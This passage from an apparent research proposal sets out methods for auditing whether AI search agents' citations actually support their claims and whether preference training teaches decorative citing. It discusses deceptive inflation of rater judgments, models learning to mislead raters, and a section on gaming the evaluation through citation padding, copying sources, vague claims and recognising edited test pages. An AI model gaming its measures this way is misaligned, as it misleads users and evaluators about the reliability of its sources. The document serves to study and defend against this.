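3. Draw a new sensitivity and specificity from the range that the human labels allow.
4. Apply the correction formula.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

For a single system, though, the judge may not be worth correcting. If people labelled 200 of the pairs, two from each answer, and the auditor ignored the judge, the interval would be about 10% to 21%. That is narrower than the corrected judge's interval, which needs 200 human labels anyway. A better use of the judge is to combine the two. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests one such method, PPI++:

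estimate = human rate on the labelled pairs + λ × (judged rate on the other pairs − judged rate on the labelled pairs).

The weight λ is larger when the judge agrees more closely with people. With the judge in this example and thousands of extra judged pairs, 200 human labels would give an estimate as precise as one from up to about 390 human labels alone.

### The share of citations that are faithful

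Suppose a test of use then finds that 12% of the supported citations are unused. The share of all citations that are faithful is

(1 − 0.156) × (1 − 0.12) ≈ 0.74.

This assumes that the test can be used on every kind of claim. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, value substitution could be used on only about 70% of answers to factual questions. If the test covered 70% of the supported citations, the true share could be anywhere from 52%, if the model used none of the untested citations, to 77%, if it used all of them. For questions that ask for explanations, where the test could be used on only 17% of answers, the range would be 13% to 83%. An auditor should therefore publish the share of citations tested next to the estimate.

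Auditors should also ask the model each question without documents, and report separately the claims it got right in that test but changed when the page was edited. This shows how much of the 74% depends on counting those citations as used.

### Support sensitivity

A complementary test asks whether the model would still cite a page that no longer supported the claim. Let d be a page and c a claim that the model cited it for. The experimenter makes two edited versions of d. One lacks the passage that supports c, and the other lacks a passage of similar length that has nothing to do with c. Then

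support sensitivity = P(model cites d for c | unrelated passage removed) − P(model cites d for c | supporting passage removed).

Editing both versions matters because any edit can change an answer slightly. *SELD* (2026), which studies the loss of evidence when software shortens documents, also deleted a key sentence and, separately, a control sentence. In 63% to 78% of cases, neither deletion changed the answer. Comparing only the answers would reveal little in those cases, but the citations could still differ.

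The difference alone can mislead, as three invented models show.

| Model | Cites the page, unrelated passage removed | Cites the page, supporting passage removed | Support sensitivity | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks its sources | 90% | 9% | 81 points | 10% |
| Matches words | 90% | 81% | 9 points | 90% |
| Rarely cites | 10% | 1% | 9 points | 10% |

The surviving share is the second rate divided by the first. It distinguishes the model that matches words from the one that rarely cites, even though both have the same support sensitivity.

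The experimenter also records whether the model drops the claim, keeps it with another source or no citation, or keeps it and still links to the edited page. Only the last is a sign that the citation is decorative. Dropping the claim suggests that the model depended on the page, but keeping it doesn't prove that the claim came from memory if another page contains the same fact.

Like planting, the test can't show where a claim came from, so it doesn't replace value substitution.

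*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a related test that removes a whole source and checks whether the answer or its citations change. But a model can't cite a removed page, so it could pass even if it chose links by matching words. Support sensitivity instead keeps the page and changes only the evidence.

### Editing a page without leaving clues

If an answer claims that Spain beat England 2–1 and cites a match report, the experimenter replaces the sentence that gives the score with one of similar length about the crowd, and keeps both teams' names. In the control version, the experimenter replaces a sentence about the referee instead. The experimenter must also remove the score from the headline, the search excerpt and the page title, or the model could read it there.

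*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) shows why the replacement should stay on the subject. Counting how many of a question's words appeared in a passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993. The score fell to 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. Deleting a passage can also leave a clue, because it shortens the evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) similarly argues that how researchers build the insufficient evidence determines what a test of fact-checking software can show.

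The closest existing test is PFaithBench, from *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026). Each model gets every question twice, once with enough information to answer it and once after a minimal edit that removes the key fact. The model should answer the first time and decline the second. Most of the 39 models answered too readily. Qwen3.6-27B still answered 28% of the questions after the edit, and 57% when it reasoned at length first. Support sensitivity also tests whether a model cites the edited text, which PFaithBench does not.

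Models will probably notice deleted facts less often than substituted ones, because a deletion adds no false statement to the page. To check whether the edits are noticeable, the experimenter can show another model both versions of a page and ask which one was edited. If it identifies the edited version more often than chance, the edits need rewriting. In substitution tests, answers that repeat the altered fact but question it should have their own category.

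Search agents are harder to test because they choose their own queries. The experimenter should run the agent on a stored set of pages so that the same query always returns the same results. The experimenter should also run each version several times because agents vary from one run to the next.

### Varying what raters see

These tests can show that a model's citations are decorative, but not whether training made them so. The proposed experiment trains copies of the same model in different ways, starting from an open search model that has already learned to follow instructions.

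| Copies | What the raters and the reward model see |
|---|---|
| Markers only | The answer with numbered citation markers that nobody can open |
| Checked excerpts | The same, plus the relevant passage from each source and a checker's verdict on it |
| Citations hidden | The answer with its markers removed |
| Link counter | No raters; the reward rises with the number of links |

The markers-only raters stand in for the voters in Miroyan and colleagues' study, who seemed to like irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. The link counter is a positive control because it should produce decorative citations. If the tests find none in that copy, then finding none in the other copies is only weak evidence that they cite faithfully.

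Theory gives some reason to expect a difference. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses training on the judgments of people who see only part of what a model does. It proves that if the behaviour this training favours most differs from the best behaviour, at least one of two faults must appear. In deceptive inflation, the model gets a better score by making raters overestimate its performance more. In overjustification, it makes raters underestimate its performance less, but its real performance suffers. An unsupported link would be deceptive inflation. Overjustification might be effort spent on reassuring but redundant links, so the experiment should count those too.

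An earlier experiment shows how easily the set-up can create the result. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that models trained to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers became better at convincing people but no more accurate. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reward model had never seen the stories, and that the model in training had received extracts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues provided the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They retested only one of the settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

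In the citation experiment, every copy must therefore receive the full retrieved pages, so that it can always cite honestly. The reward model for the checked-excerpt copies must also receive the excerpts, or it can't learn why raters preferred one answer. The experimenter deliberately withholds sources from the markers-only raters and should say so when reporting the result, since Wen and colleagues' paper didn't mention what its reward model lacked.

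Before training any models, the experimenter should randomly assign raters to the three groups and show every group the same pairs of answers. If the groups vote the same way, training on their votes can't produce different models, and the experiment can stop there. If markers-only raters favour unsupported citations more than the others do, that alone is a useful finding. The analysis has to account for answer length, which can affect votes more than citations do. In one collection that Hou and colleagues studied, an answer was 21.4 percentage points more likely to win when its length advantage over the other answer was one standard deviation larger.

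### What would confirm or refute learned decoration

The main outcome is the surviving share, because a copy doesn't raise it merely by citing more often. The experimenter also counts citations per claim and has raters audit the unedited answers.

| Result after training | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The surviving share is higher in the markers-only copies than in the other two rated groups | Confirms that approval of unchecked citations teaches decoration |
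| It is higher in both the markers-only and checked-excerpt copies than in the citations-hidden copies | Approval of visible citations teaches decoration, and excerpts don't prevent it |
| The markers-only copies cite more often, but their surviving share is no higher | They learned to cite more, not to decorate |
| It rises equally in all three rated groups | Something else in the training is responsible |
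| It rises only in the link counter | Refutes learned decoration for this model, these raters and this amount of training |
| It rises nowhere | The training or the test was too weak to decide |

An experiment that finds no difference between groups rules out only differences large enough for it to have detected. Khan and Bhuyan estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole questions, since one question could produce up to seven claims. That accounts for variation between questions, but training the same model twice can also give different results. Suppose the surviving share varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With three runs per group, two groups would have to differ by about 4.5 points to reach statistical significance. With five runs per group, about 3 points would be enough.

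The experimenter must also measure the judge's accuracy separately for each group. Suppose 25% of citations from the markers-only copies are unsupported, but those copies have learned to write citations that fool the judge, so its sensitivity for that group falls from 0.85 to 0.60. The judge will label 21.0% of their citations unsupported. If the true rate for the checked-excerpt copies is 18% and the judge's sensitivity for them is still 0.85, it will label 21.9% of theirs unsupported. The markers-only copies will look slightly better even though they are worse. Correcting both figures with a sensitivity of 0.85 gives 16.9% and 18.0%, which still ranks the groups in the wrong order.

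Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data when comparing two models' accuracy on biology questions. The judges were much better at grading one model's answers than the other's. Applying the same correction to both models made the more accurate one appear less accurate, and the confidence interval excluded the true value.

Even a clear result would apply only to preference training. In Naboulsi's models, most of the rise in citing came earlier, when the models were trained to imitate example answers. A second experiment could train copies of a base model on sets of example answers that differ only in whether their citations support the claims.

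### Ways to game the evaluation

Once developers train on a measure, models may learn to raise the score without citing more faithfully. Each shortcut needs its own safeguard.

**Citing too much.** Zhang and colleagues penalise irrelevant citations, while *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) penalises answers with more than 3.5 citations per source. Under that fixed limit, an answer with ten sources could have 35 citations without penalty, even if many of them were padding. Checking whether each citation adds support that the others don't would catch more of the padding.

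In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the judge's instructions describe a fully supported statement and its source as "almost identical". A model can meet this standard by copying sentences from the source. Auditors should therefore measure how much wording an answer shares with its sources and include accurate paraphrases when they test the judge.

A vague claim is easier to support than a precise one, so an agent can score better on faithfulness by saying less. An answer that says opioids "can carry some risk of addiction" could cite almost any page on the subject. For each question, the auditor should list in advance the facts a good answer needs, and report how many the answer contains.

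If developers train a model on edited pages, it may learn to recognise them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained models to decline unanswerable questions. When the answerable and unanswerable examples came from different collections, the models could learn to tell the collections apart instead of checking whether the text contained the answer. The final evaluation should therefore use topics and editing methods that never appeared in training.

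Auditors also need a judge that developers haven't used as a training reward. Judges can change over time, so auditors should give the judge answers from all systems in random order and regularly recheck it on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs.

### What it would cost

The audit is affordable. If a rater needs five minutes per pair, having two raters each label all 400 pairs takes about 67 hours of work in total. Measuring support sensitivity on 200 claims, with two edited pages per claim and five runs per page, would take 2,000 agent runs. That could be expensive with a commercial research agent but not with a small open model. Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole study, with 36,690 scored records, on free cloud computers.

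Training costs more. Each of Chandna and colleagues' runs needed about eight Nvidia A100 processors for three days. Three runs for each of the three rated groups, plus one for the link counter, would make ten runs, or 5,760 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $12,000. Training a search agent that reads long pages could cost several times as much.

Checking the excerpts would probably take the most work. If the experimenter collected votes on 5,000 pairs of answers, with three citations in each answer, checkers would have to verify 30,000 citations. That would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Using short answers would reduce the number of citations, and an AI judge could propose verdicts for people to review.

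A cheaper version would replace the raters with AI judges, some of which see only the answer while others also read the sources. Shao and colleagues have already built a reward using the second kind of judge. This version would test whether training on automated approval teaches agents to cite for show, and could show whether the larger experiment is worth paying for. It couldn't establish whether human approval has the same effect, because people and AI judges respond differently to citations.
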